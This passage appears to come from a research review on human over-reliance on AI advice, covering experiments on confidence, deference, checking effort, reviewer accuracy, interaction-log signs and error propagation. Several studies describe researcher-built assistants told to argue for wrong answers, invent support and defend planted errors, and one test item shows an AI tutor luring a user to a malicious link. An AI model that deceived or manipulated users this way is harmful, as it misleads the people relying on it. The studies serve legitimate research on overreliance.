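| 4 (unasked), stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

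Access to the model nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every version. It also led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. In Study 3 without stakes, people with the model gave about 47 more wrong answers per hundred questions than people without it. About 30 of those replaced an "I don't know", and 17 replaced a right answer.

People who had nothing at stake seem to have copied almost all of the model's suggestions. The researchers' list of acceptable answers included a green turtle, which was one of the eighteen recorded answers, and white shirts, which were close to another (white with dark blue trim). Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored about 6% to 11%, and participants who had the model and nothing at stake scored 7% to 11%.

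Having money at stake made people a little more careful. In Study 2, they asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when they had no money at stake. In Study 3, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. When the model was available, having money at stake also raised the share of right answers by five to seven percentage points in each study, although the advice was the same.

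Monetary stakes did much less to restore "I don't know" answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people decline more often, and that the model would weaken this effect. In Study 2, stakes made no significant difference, perhaps because the instructions mentioned the money only once. Studies 3 and 4 repeated the payment rule at every question, and people with the model then declined about six points more often. Contrary to the prediction, the model did not significantly weaken the effect of stakes in any of the three studies. But people with the model declined so rarely to begin with that, even after the six-point increase, they still declined far less often than everyone else.

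Under the payment rule in Study 3, a typical person with the model would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and a typical person without it about 3 cents. Anyone who declined all six would have lost nothing.

Showing people the advice unasked had much the same effect as letting them request it. Search engines, writing assistants and office software increasingly display suggestions before anyone asks, so a log of requests won't include everyone the model has influenced. Tracking the share of "I don't know" answers might be more useful. If staff passed 30% of difficult cases to a specialist before a new tool arrived and 2% afterwards, either the tool is very good or they have stopped noticing what they don't know.

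These experiments do not show how often current models mislead people. In July 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions. All three correctly answered the questions about the uniform, a hairstyle from *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and a pet cat from *Joseph: King of Dreams*, but failed the one about Monica's vehicle. Someone who copied a newer model's answers would have done much better than the participants did alone. Marcoccia and colleagues say they aimed to isolate what people do when an unreliable answer is available, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually right. They probably would, though fewer people would be worse off as a result.

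### Confidence rises whether or not the answer is right

In Shaw and Nave's first study, access to the assistant raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Part of that increase was justified, because their average accuracy was also higher. But the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 26 points with access and about 20 without, and people whose assistant had been wrong more often were not significantly less confident.

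In the third study, where people rated their confidence in each answer separately, they were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. Still, the odds that an answer was right were 22% higher for every ten points of extra confidence.

The film questions produced a far larger gap between confidence and accuracy. In Study 2 without stakes, people who had no model rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. People with the model rated theirs at 75.9 and got 10% right. Stakes barely changed this, with confidence at 73.5 and 17% right. A confidence rating is not quite an estimate of the chance of being right, but no reasonable reading of the scale would explain a gap that wide.

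People may even be more confident when the model is wrong. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants given a wrong answer were slightly more confident than those given a right one, asked follow-up questions less often (29% vs. 34%) and spent less time on the question (63 vs. 71 seconds). The researchers suggest that the wrong answers may have matched what participants already believed. The same could be true of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where the assistant's errors confirmed people's first thoughts.

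How an answer sounds may also affect how confident people are in it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable". An auditor who rechecks only the decisions staff felt unsure about will miss many of the errors that came from the model.

### Whether it is reasonable to defer

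Following a wrong suggestion can still be good judgement. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", and in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Nave is concerned because people whose assistant was wrong did worse than people with no assistant, and were also more confident.

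The objection applies even to their own experiment. The assistant in Study 1 was right about half the time, and unaided people were right 45.8% of the time, so someone who copied every answer would have done slightly better than the average person working alone. The best policy was to check each answer, which is easy with these puzzles. But it still takes effort, and the participants in Study 1 earned nothing extra for it.

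Shaw and Nave argue that Study 3 helps rule out a simple form of this explanation, that people followed the assistant only because it seemed accurate. If so, learning after each puzzle whether they were right should have weakened the habit. It did, but people with pay and feedback still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they had asked for. Copying was also a bad policy for this group, since they could solve 64.2% of the puzzles alone. But they had only seven puzzles to learn from, and much of the feedback would have shown that the assistant was right, so they could reasonably have needed longer to give up on it.

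Marcoccia and colleagues designed their film questions to rule out the objection that people who follow the advice are sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. They argue that this can't have been the case because the advice was nearly always wrong. The argument doesn't quite work, because whether a choice is reasonable depends on what a person could have known when making it. Participants saw answers from an unnamed AI and never found out that the answers were wrong. Most people's experience of such tools would suggest that they can easily answer questions about films.

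A right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten, so answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. People with the model reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. People without it reported 37.7, which suggests that many of them should have declined, yet they declined only 21% of the time. On this rough comparison of averages, people with the model acted more consistently with their beliefs, but they were wrong to believe the model.

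A better reply from Marcoccia and colleagues is that people with the model gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some must have abandoned an answer they knew or could have worked out. Disagreement with someone else normally lowers people's confidence, and research on human advice finds that they typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. Here, people adopted the advice and became more confident. When money was at stake, they got more questions right with the same advice, so they could have rejected some of it without the money too. They weren't doing their best without stakes, but that doesn't make them foolish, since they had little reason to work harder on a film quiz.

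If deferring to a good source is reasonable, people should defer less to a bad one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using psychology students and two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each student discussed five questions with an assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first two experiments. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

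In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of those whose assistant had been right on all four earlier questions adopted its answer, compared with 80% of those whose assistant had been right on half of them and 61% of those whose assistant had been wrong on all four. In the second experiment, students received no feedback, and the three groups adopted the assistant's answer at nearly the same rate (90%, 88% and 89%).

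Those students had been least sure of their answer to the fifth question, so they had little reason to resist. In the third experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average). With feedback, 67% of students gave up their right answer if the assistant had always been right before, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

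These results partly support the objection. When students could see the assistant's record, they sensibly adjusted how much they relied on it. But they trusted it from the start, and without feedback nothing corrected that trust. Students in the second experiment rated the always-wrong assistant as making more errors than the always-right one, but they followed it just as often. Jones and colleagues also found that people adopted a model's advice more often than a human adviser's (83% of the time, against 65%), so the high initial reliance is not simply how people treat any adviser.

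The assistants in these experiments tried to persuade people, which ordinary assistants mostly do not do. In the third experiment, the assistant's arguments influenced students much more than its answer alone did. Of the students who talked with the assistant, 42% adopted its wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating it.

At work, feedback is often late or missing. Jones and colleagues add that people mostly consult models about things they don't already know, which makes it hard for them to spot mistakes by themselves.

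## Why people stop deliberating and how shortcuts show

Checking a suggestion takes effort, and with a good model most checks find nothing wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain, mostly without realising it. If they are right, people stop deliberating when it no longer seems worth the effort, and over-reliance should change with the effort required and the potential gain.

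Vasconcelos and colleagues set out the account in words, but a simple version fits on one line. A person checks a suggestion when

e·d·L > c

Here e is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, d is the chance that a check would catch and correct the error, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and c is the time and effort checking takes.

A more accurate model can lead to more wrong decisions even when people act sensibly. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and each error costs $200. A ten-minute check costs $5 of somebody's time and catches 60% of the errors. Checking saves $6 per case on average (0.05 × 0.6 × $200), so it is worthwhile, and 2% of the final decisions are wrong. If the company switches to a model that is wrong in only 4% of cases, checking saves $4.80, which is less than it costs, so a sensible person stops. Now 4% of the final decisions are wrong, twice as many as before,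 but the total cost per decision has fallen from $9 to $8.

A check may be worthwhile for an employer but not for the employee who does it. The employee spends the ten minutes, while the company or its customers bear most of the loss. With the first model, an employee who bears only a tenth of the loss gains 60 cents from a check that costs $5.

### Testing the effort account with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account by asking people online which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as unaided people in pilot tests (83.5%). Some participants also saw the AI's route. Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who checked the route closely could catch the error.

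When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Drawing the route on the maze made no clear difference in either size, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone. Written directions ("left, left, up") were harder to follow and did no better than showing no route. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the people who saw that version accepted a wrong exit, but there were only 15 of them.

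In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. But drawing the route had an estimated effect more than twice as large as that of the extra pay. Organisations may do better by making checks easier than by telling staff how much accuracy matters.

The researchers expected the drawn route to help in medium-sized mazes, but it didn't, and they suggested afterwards that those mazes weren't hard enough. Their account is difficult to refute if they can change what counts as hard enough after each result. Their last experiment partly addresses this problem by measuring how much money an explanation was worth to people. People valued an explanation more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

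Language model explanations are usually harder to check than the drawn routes were. They are more like the written directions, and a mistaken explanation may not contain an error as obvious as a route through a wall.

### Whether better AI makes people careless

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, they should check an accurate AI less than an inaccurate one. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter chose whom to interview from 44 job applications, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so the right answers were known.

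Recruiters worked alone or with one of three algorithms, none of them a language model. Those with an algorithm were told roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications, and the other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20. In the table, the figure for each algorithm is the average for recruiters working alone plus the algorithm's estimated effect.

| Help | Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
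|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| "Bad" AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| "Good" AI | 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| "Perfect" AI | Over 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the bad AI did better than those with the good AI on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it (about 7.4, against 7.2), but the difference was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). These figures only partly support the usual account, given in HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, that the bad-AI group outperformed the other because they stayed vigilant.

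The evidence on effort is stronger. Recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the bad AI spent about ten seconds longer. The clearest effect was that the bad AI slowed people down, which doesn't quite show that the good AI made them lazy. Recruiters with the bad AI did not click on significantly more sections of the applications, so it is unclear what they did with the extra time.

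Recruiters followed the bad AI 53% of the time and the good AI 74% of the time, but these rates are harder to interpret. Taken at face value, the 53% means that the bad-AI group rejected about 95% of the AI's wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones, the only combination that gives 75.4% accuracy. That would be remarkable for people who were right 72% of the time alone, especially since they were told that the AI's mistakes were on close calls.

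A more basic objection, from Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, is that the high-quality AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had left it alone. By this standard, they relied on it too little. Collins also quotes a popular book's claim that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, although in the experiment they did slightly better.

Another objection is that the instructions described the two AIs differently. Recruiters read that the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the bad AI had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects this wording mattered more than the accuracy figures, and doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The experiment can't separate the two effects, so a company might get the same extra care by describing a good model more modestly.

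Dell'Acqua's mathematical model also assumes that investigating a candidate always reveals the truth, but real recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. In the model, a person uses the AI's signal to estimate the chance that a candidate is good. The person investigates if that chance lies between C and 1 − C, where C is the burden of effort, and otherwise follows the AI. A more precise AI pushes the estimates towards 0 or 1, so the person investigates less often. Because investigation never fails, a useless AI leads to perfect decisions, and a fairly good one leads to some errors. Dell'Acqua notes that a more realistic version would keep the same tension between accuracy and effort, but the loss from reduced effort is smaller when effort achieves less.

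The effort account doesn't easily explain how the group with the perfect AI behaved. Their best policy was to copy every recommendation, yet they spent nearly as long on each application as people working alone and rejected about 15% of the recommendations. Perhaps they didn't believe the claim that the AI was nearly perfect. Dell'Acqua also hired them for a full hour, so they had little to gain by hurrying. Or they may have wanted to contribute something of their own, a motive that fits the effort account only if the satisfaction of doing the work is treated as a benefit.

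### Which errors reviewers catch

Many employees now check a model's work instead of doing the work themselves. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people, recruited online, to review figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers had actually written the figures, using mistakes that language models make. Each participant saw ten tables and marked the figure beside each as correct or incorrect. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

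Whether participants caught an error depended most on its type. They caught 82% of typing errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In a table that required similar knowledge, the suggested figure was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it.

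Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. As the effort account predicts, they objected less often and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68%, against 66%), though this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. Looking for the correct figure may have shown some people that their objection was mistaken. In ordinary work, where most suggestions are right, avoiding these false corrections would matter even more for overall accuracy. Whether that outweighs the extra missed errors depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

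Two other changes had no clear effect. One was a bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants. The maze experiment paid for every right answer, so the bonus for reviewers may have been too small or too unlikely, or they may already have been trying hard. In the formula, d is close to zero if a person doesn't understand the rules, so raising L does little.

The other was whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Three errors in a row should make people more suspicious, but only if they notice the errors. This fits the finding that students adjusted to an assistant's record only when somebody told them the correct answers.

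Among participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so some other trait may explain the difference. The sceptics might also have lost their advantage if most suggestions had been correct.

Checking can also become harder the longer a person relies on a model. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long team project. Some let AI make their design decisions and ended up with code they couldn't understand, which made them rely on AI even more. The students described pressure from unfamiliar technology, deadlines they couldn't control and an expectation that they would use AI. Unfamiliar technology makes checking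 harder, and deadlines leave less time for it. The expectation adds social pressure, because a student who works without AI may seem to be doing the project wrong.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how common this spiral is. Some students escaped it. They learned the technology they had been avoiding, asked the AI to work in small steps they could test, and edited its plans before it wrote any code.

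### A third system or a system zero

Other researchers think AI changes more than how much effort thinking takes. Dual-process theories in psychology distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning done by an AI. In their Tri-System Theory, cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender are two of several routes to a decision. Another is verify-then-adopt, in which the person checks the AI's answer before accepting it. In override-then-rationalise, the person rejects the answer and then finds reasons for doing so.

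According to the theory, fast, fluent and authoritative answers encourage surrender, while answers that are surprising or awkward to read can prompt deliberation. Shaw and Nave also write that AI changes how much effort thinking takes and how much people gain from it, so their theory overlaps with the effort account. The routes are useful labels for an auditor, who can seldom tell from a final answer which route a person took.

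Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, raise three objections to the theory. They say cognitive surrender is just the deference people have always shown to confident doctors and colleagues. They argue that experiments in which people choose to consult a chatbot are becoming unrepresentative, because AI increasingly filters search results and ranks options before anyone asks. They also think the theory contradicts itself by treating AI as a system of the mind, because people can surrender only to something outside themselves.

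The second objection matters most for anyone running a decision process, since people can't scrutinise an option they were never shown. The third is mostly about terminology, because Shaw and Nave define System 3 as external from the start, and their experimental results do not depend on whether it counts as part of the mind.

The critics' first objection seems to conflict with their own evidence. They expect people to defer to a confident human adviser much as they do to AI, but they also cite research in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did, and they take this as a sign of a different mechanism. In an experiment described earlier, students followed a model's advice more often than a human adviser's, but that could be a difference of degree rather than mechanism.

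Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues call AI "System 0", a layer that shapes information before intuition or deliberation begins. They argue that habitual use can make it part of how a person thinks. They warn of "cognitive colonization", in which people absorb goals that a company built into its system, such as keeping users engaged, and experience the resulting judgements as their own.

These accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when something changes:

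- **A more polished answer.** If two answers are equally reliable and equally easy to check, the effort account predicts that people will check them equally often. Tri-System Theory predicts more surrender to the one that reads more smoothly.
- **An easier check.** The effort account predicts that people will catch more errors. System 0 implies that this won't help with information that the AI has already filtered out.
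- **Taking the AI away.** On the effort account, people should go back to working as they did before, unless their skills have faded. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues predict that the AI's slant will persist.

They cite a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute in support of the last prediction. People who had worked with a biased AI on simulated medical diagnoses repeated its bias after they stopped using it. Ordinary learning could explain this result, since people also repeat what a mistaken teacher taught them. Organisations should still take the possibility seriously, because a test of someone's unaided accuracy after months with a model may measure habits picked up from the model.

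The critics also say Tri-System Theory predicts that people will know they deferred to the AI, while System 0 predicts that they will mistake the AI's ideas for their own. This contrast is doubtful because Shaw and Nave define surrender as adopting the AI's judgement as one's own. No experiment has directly tested the three accounts against one another.

### Five patterns in the logs

A final answer doesn't show how a person reached it, so some researchers study what people do while they work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people, mostly students, as they worked with a chat assistant built on GPT-4.

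Participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The researchers had the assistant give a wrong ranking, insert 11 errors into the summary and include 20 false statements in its travel advice. The assistant defended these errors when participants challenged them.

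For the article and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the rankings, they compared how far each person's answer was from an expert's with and without the assistant. They cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. Of 154 groups, 54 gave consistent results in a test on separate data, and 18 of those came from people with clearly high or low over-reliance. The researchers inspected typical stretches and identified five patterns.

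**Wholesale copying.** When planning the trip, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. People with low over-reliance copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text.

**Skipped task reading.** In the summary and trip tasks, some people began by scrolling slowly through the task page, pausing occasionally. No group with high over-reliance showed this pattern. One careful participant recalled having "a rough outline in my mind" before using the assistant.

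When ranking the survival items, some people went back to the assistant's answer before placing each one, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. People with low over-reliance tended to read the answer first and then place several items without going back. One of them had asked about conditions on the moon and used the replies to work out a ranking.

**Coarse navigation and editing.** In the summary, people with high over-reliance scrolled quickly to obvious places, such as the start of the article or the answer box, and moved long blocks of text. People with low over-reliance placed the cursor precisely and changed individual words and phrases.

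**Hesitation followed by acceptance.** Some people paused for a long time during the ranking task, questioned the assistant and then accepted its answer. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another said they had discussed a disagreement with the assistant until "it convinced me". This pattern came from only nine people, but it is the most interesting one because they had noticed something might be wrong.

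The people who hesitated do not fit the definition of cognitive surrender well, since they scrutinised the answer. Their mistake was asking the assistant to check its own work. On the effort account, a follow-up question is attractive because it takes little effort, but it is unlikely to catch an error if the model's reply justifies its first answer. An auditor who counts follow-up questions as evidence of care would credit these participants with a check that had failed.

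The link between copying and over-reliance is partly a result of the experiment's design. The assistant's travel advice contained many planted errors, so anyone who pasted more of it would usually end up with more errors. With an accurate assistant, the same behaviour could have produced a better plan in less time. The recordings can therefore be used to detect reliance, but identifying over-reliance also requires checking whether the suggestions were right.

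Liu and colleagues also gave each short stretch of recording the person's score for the whole task. A pattern therefore shows what people with high scores tended to do at some point, but not that they adopted an error at that moment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge having too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

### Leading the model or following it

The wording of a request can also suggest who is directing the work. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) watched eight students with limited experience use ChatGPT to repair a machine learning program. The program predicted whether a person had a high income, and the researchers had planted three problems that made its predictions worse. The students had an hour for the whole session and thought aloud as they worked.

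The researchers classified each exchange by whether the student was leading ChatGPT or following it. A student who was leading might form a theory about the fault and ask which settings mattered most for this kind of program, while one who was following might ask, "What is wrong with this code?" and try whatever ChatGPT suggested.

Four of the five best performers led in at least half of their exchanges with ChatGPT. Over-reliance was more common when students followed, and under-reliance was more common when they led. Students who led could still over-rely on ChatGPT, because when they asked for code based on a mistaken theory, it would supply the code without questioning the theory. Open questions sometimes produced lists of more than ten possible fixes, and students overlooked good ones.

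Prior knowledge could explain much of this. The students' scores on a short quiz before the task correlated strongly with how well their repaired programs worked (r = 0.93). Someone who understands machine learning can ask a specific question and recognise a bad answer, so teaching novices to phrase their requests like experts might not improve their results. The study had only eight participants, so it can suggest behaviours to look for but can't show how common they are.

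### Signs an auditor could log

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these records. Cassee and colleagues found that students' surrender of judgement did not show up in their answers to fixed survey questions, only when they described their work in their own words. An auditor can log each of the following signs, but each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it might indicate over-reliance | What else could produce it |
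|---|---|---|
| Little time on the task page before the first request | The person has no view of their own to compare with the answer | They know this type of task well, or read the instructions elsewhere |
| Long passages pasted with few edits | Errors pass straight into the finished work | The text is good, or the person corrected it in the chat first |
| A return to the model for every item | The person is copying one answer at a time | The list is too long to remember, or they are comparing each item with their own view |
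| Fast scrolling and changes to large blocks only | The person is not reading the details | They know the document well, or leave detailed editing until last |
| A long pause, a follow-up question, then acceptance | The model talked the person out of a justified doubt | The model's argument was right, or something interrupted the person |
| Broad requests such as "What is wrong with this?" | The model is directing the work | The person is exploring before choosing an approach |
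| Very few corrections | The person accepts errors | The model is accurate, or the correction form takes too long |
| Little time per case | The person is not checking | The cases are easy, or the person is skilled |

Time per case is a particularly uncertain sign of deliberation. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the total time people spent and their accuracy. After they controlled for other characteristics, slower participants were somewhat more accurate and caught more errors, but also rejected more correct figures. On average, people spent the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones.

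None of these signs shows what caused an error. Tiredness alone may make an employee skip the instructions, paste whole paragraphs and miss mistakes. Liu and colleagues list task difficulty, deadlines, motivation and expertise among the other possible influences. If a company disabled copy and paste, a careless employee could still retype the same mistake. To find out whether reading the task first prevents errors, the company would have to require it for a random half of its staff and compare the accuracy of their final work with everyone else's.

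A sign of over-reliance can still help an auditor decide which decisions to recheck. Suppose over-reliance affects 100 of 1,000 decisions, and the sign appears in 60% of those and 20% of the rest. The auditor would then flag 240 decisions, 60 with over-reliance and 180 without. Disciplining staff for every flagged decision would be wrong three times out of four. But rechecking the flagged decisions would find 60 cases, while rechecking 240 decisions at random would find about 24. The other 40 cases don't show the sign, so the auditor would also need to recheck a random sample of unflagged decisions to estimate how many were missed.

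## Whether limiting the model to intermediate steps protects the final result

Many organisations let a language model summarise the evidence, list the options or draft a plan, but leave the decision to a person. They hope this protects the quality of the result, because the person can correct or ignore anything the model got wrong.

This arrangement can fail in three ways:

- **An uncaught error passes down the chain.** A summary gives a job candidate two years of experience instead of twelve, and every later step treats the figure as true.
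- **An early suggestion narrows what people consider.** The model proposes five criteria for the job, and nobody thinks of a sixth.
- **The person lacks understanding that a later step needs.** A manager who has read only summaries doesn't know enough about the candidates to ask good questions at the interview.

Only the wrong figure is a mistake that a checker could find. The five criteria and the summaries may all be accurate.

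### How small errors add up

Suppose a decision depends on five steps, all of which have to be right. The model gets each step wrong 5% of the time, and a person checks its work before the next step begins. If e is the model's error rate, k is the share of errors the person catches and corrects, and n is the number of steps, the share of chains with no error left in them is

(1 − e·(1 − k))ⁿ

If a model is right 95% of the time at each of five steps, about 77% of the chains are error-free with no checking (0.95⁵). If a person reviews every step and catches 60% of the errors, 2% of the steps still contain one, and about 90% of the chains are error-free (0.98⁵). If the person catches only 20%, about 82% are error-free (0.96⁵), so almost one chain in five still contains a mistake.

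The share of error-free chains depends on the kind of error. Beck and colleagues found catch rates of 82% for typing errors and 31% for errors in applying the reporting rules. At the first rate, 96% of five-step chains would be error-free, compared with 84% at the second.

The formula treats errors as independent, but they often have a common cause. A model that misinterprets a request may get all five steps wrong. If errors always occurred together, 95% of the chains would be right without any checking. Errors that depend on one another can also be harder to find. If the model sets the wrong criteria for a job and then shortlists candidates correctly by those criteria, someone who checks the shortlist against the criteria will see nothing wrong.

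A decision can also be good despite an error. A mistake about a candidate's hobbies rarely changes who gets the job, and an interviewer may discover the missing ten years of experience. So the share of good decisions could be higher than the formula gives.

The formula also leaves out errors that checking introduces. If the person who catches 60% of the errors also makes 3% of the correct steps wrong, each step ends up right about 95% of the time (0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.60). Only 78% of the chains are then error-free, almost the same as with no checking.

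### Editing a plan before the model acts

People sometimes spoil good work when they review it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried out the plan in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

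The researchers scored each plan, the intermediate step, from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct.

| Task | Score of the original plan | Right result: no involvement | Approves actions | Edits plan | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
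| Alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | – | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing helped with the worst plan. The currency task required two transactions, but the plan put both in one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. It therefore always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. Even when people could edit the plan, nearly nine in ten ended up with a wrong result.

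In the alarm task, the original plan was perfect, and people who could edit it got the right result significantly less often. Editing also lowered the average plan score in the flight, trip and TV repair tasks. Approving each action helped most in the trip task, where the plan was fine but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. The average results of the four groups did not differ significantly, although people who were more involved reported a heavier mental load.

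The table also shows that the quality of a step is weak evidence about the result. The trip plan was perfect but almost always failed when nobody intervened, while the flawed credit card plan usually worked. Across all tasks, plan scores and correct results were only moderately correlated (0.40).

He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted a "yes" as misplaced whenever the plan scored below 5. Among people who couldn't edit the three flawed plans, between 79% and 97% said yes. But the credit card plan led to a correct outcome about three times in four, so trusting it was mostly reasonable. The currency plan is a better example of misplaced trust, because at least 80% of these participants trusted it and it never worked for them.

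### Splitting a question into subtasks

An organisation could give people only the parts of a task that the model is unsure about. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini break each question into subtasks, about nine on average. The model answered every subtask and rated its confidence in each answer. When its confidence fell below 80%, a participant had to supply an answer, and participants could also override the other answers. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer, which the researchers scored.

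They tested this on 122 questions from sets where the model was least confident. In the table, "people alone" means the majority answer of three people who saw no subtasks. These three could search the web and use other AI tools, but were not allowed to rely on AI alone.

| Type of question | People alone | Model alone | Split into subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 45% | 30% | 55% |
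| Long stories | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard specialist questions | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 28% | – | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Spotting a deceptive AI (three sets) | 57%, 17%, 100% | – | 0% in all three |

Splitting worked well for questions that required several separate facts, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the year of some other event. People could look up each fact, and the model could put them together. With this partial help, the final result was better than what either the people or the model achieved alone.

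People's judgement contributed little to the gain on long stories. The model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks, and the final answers had the same accuracy as the model's alone.

On the science questions, errors in the subtasks carried through to the final answer. In some cases the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, so none was referred to a person, and the combined answer was still wrong. Most of these questions also required considering several constraints at once, which is difficult when the constraints are split across subtasks. The drop from 50% to 8% may be somewhat exaggerated, because the right answer was always the first option and people who tended to pick that option would have scored well.

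The deception questions failed for a different reason. Participants had to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, a tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split this question into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered all ten perfectly without influencing the final judgment.

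Each type of question had few examples (at most ten in each deception set), so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the gardening example does not depend on sample size. The model divided up the question there, and whoever does that decides what the others will think about.

Across all 122 questions, individual participants were right about 28% of the time without help and 26% with subtasks. A third group saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, and got 38% right, about the same as the model alone. The improvement came mainly from questions the model had answered correctly. When the model was wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. They also tended to choose the first of the two suggestions, even when the second was right.

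### Starting from the model's list

Experts can also let a model's list limit what they look for. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to analyse interviews about AI policy in India, starting by listing the topics that came up. Two experts worked without the model and found 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into a list of 27. The other two received a list of 22 topics from OpenAI's GPT-4, along with transcripts it had labelled. They found 14 and 12 topics, and their combined list had 12. They mostly grouped or removed the model's topics and added few of their own.

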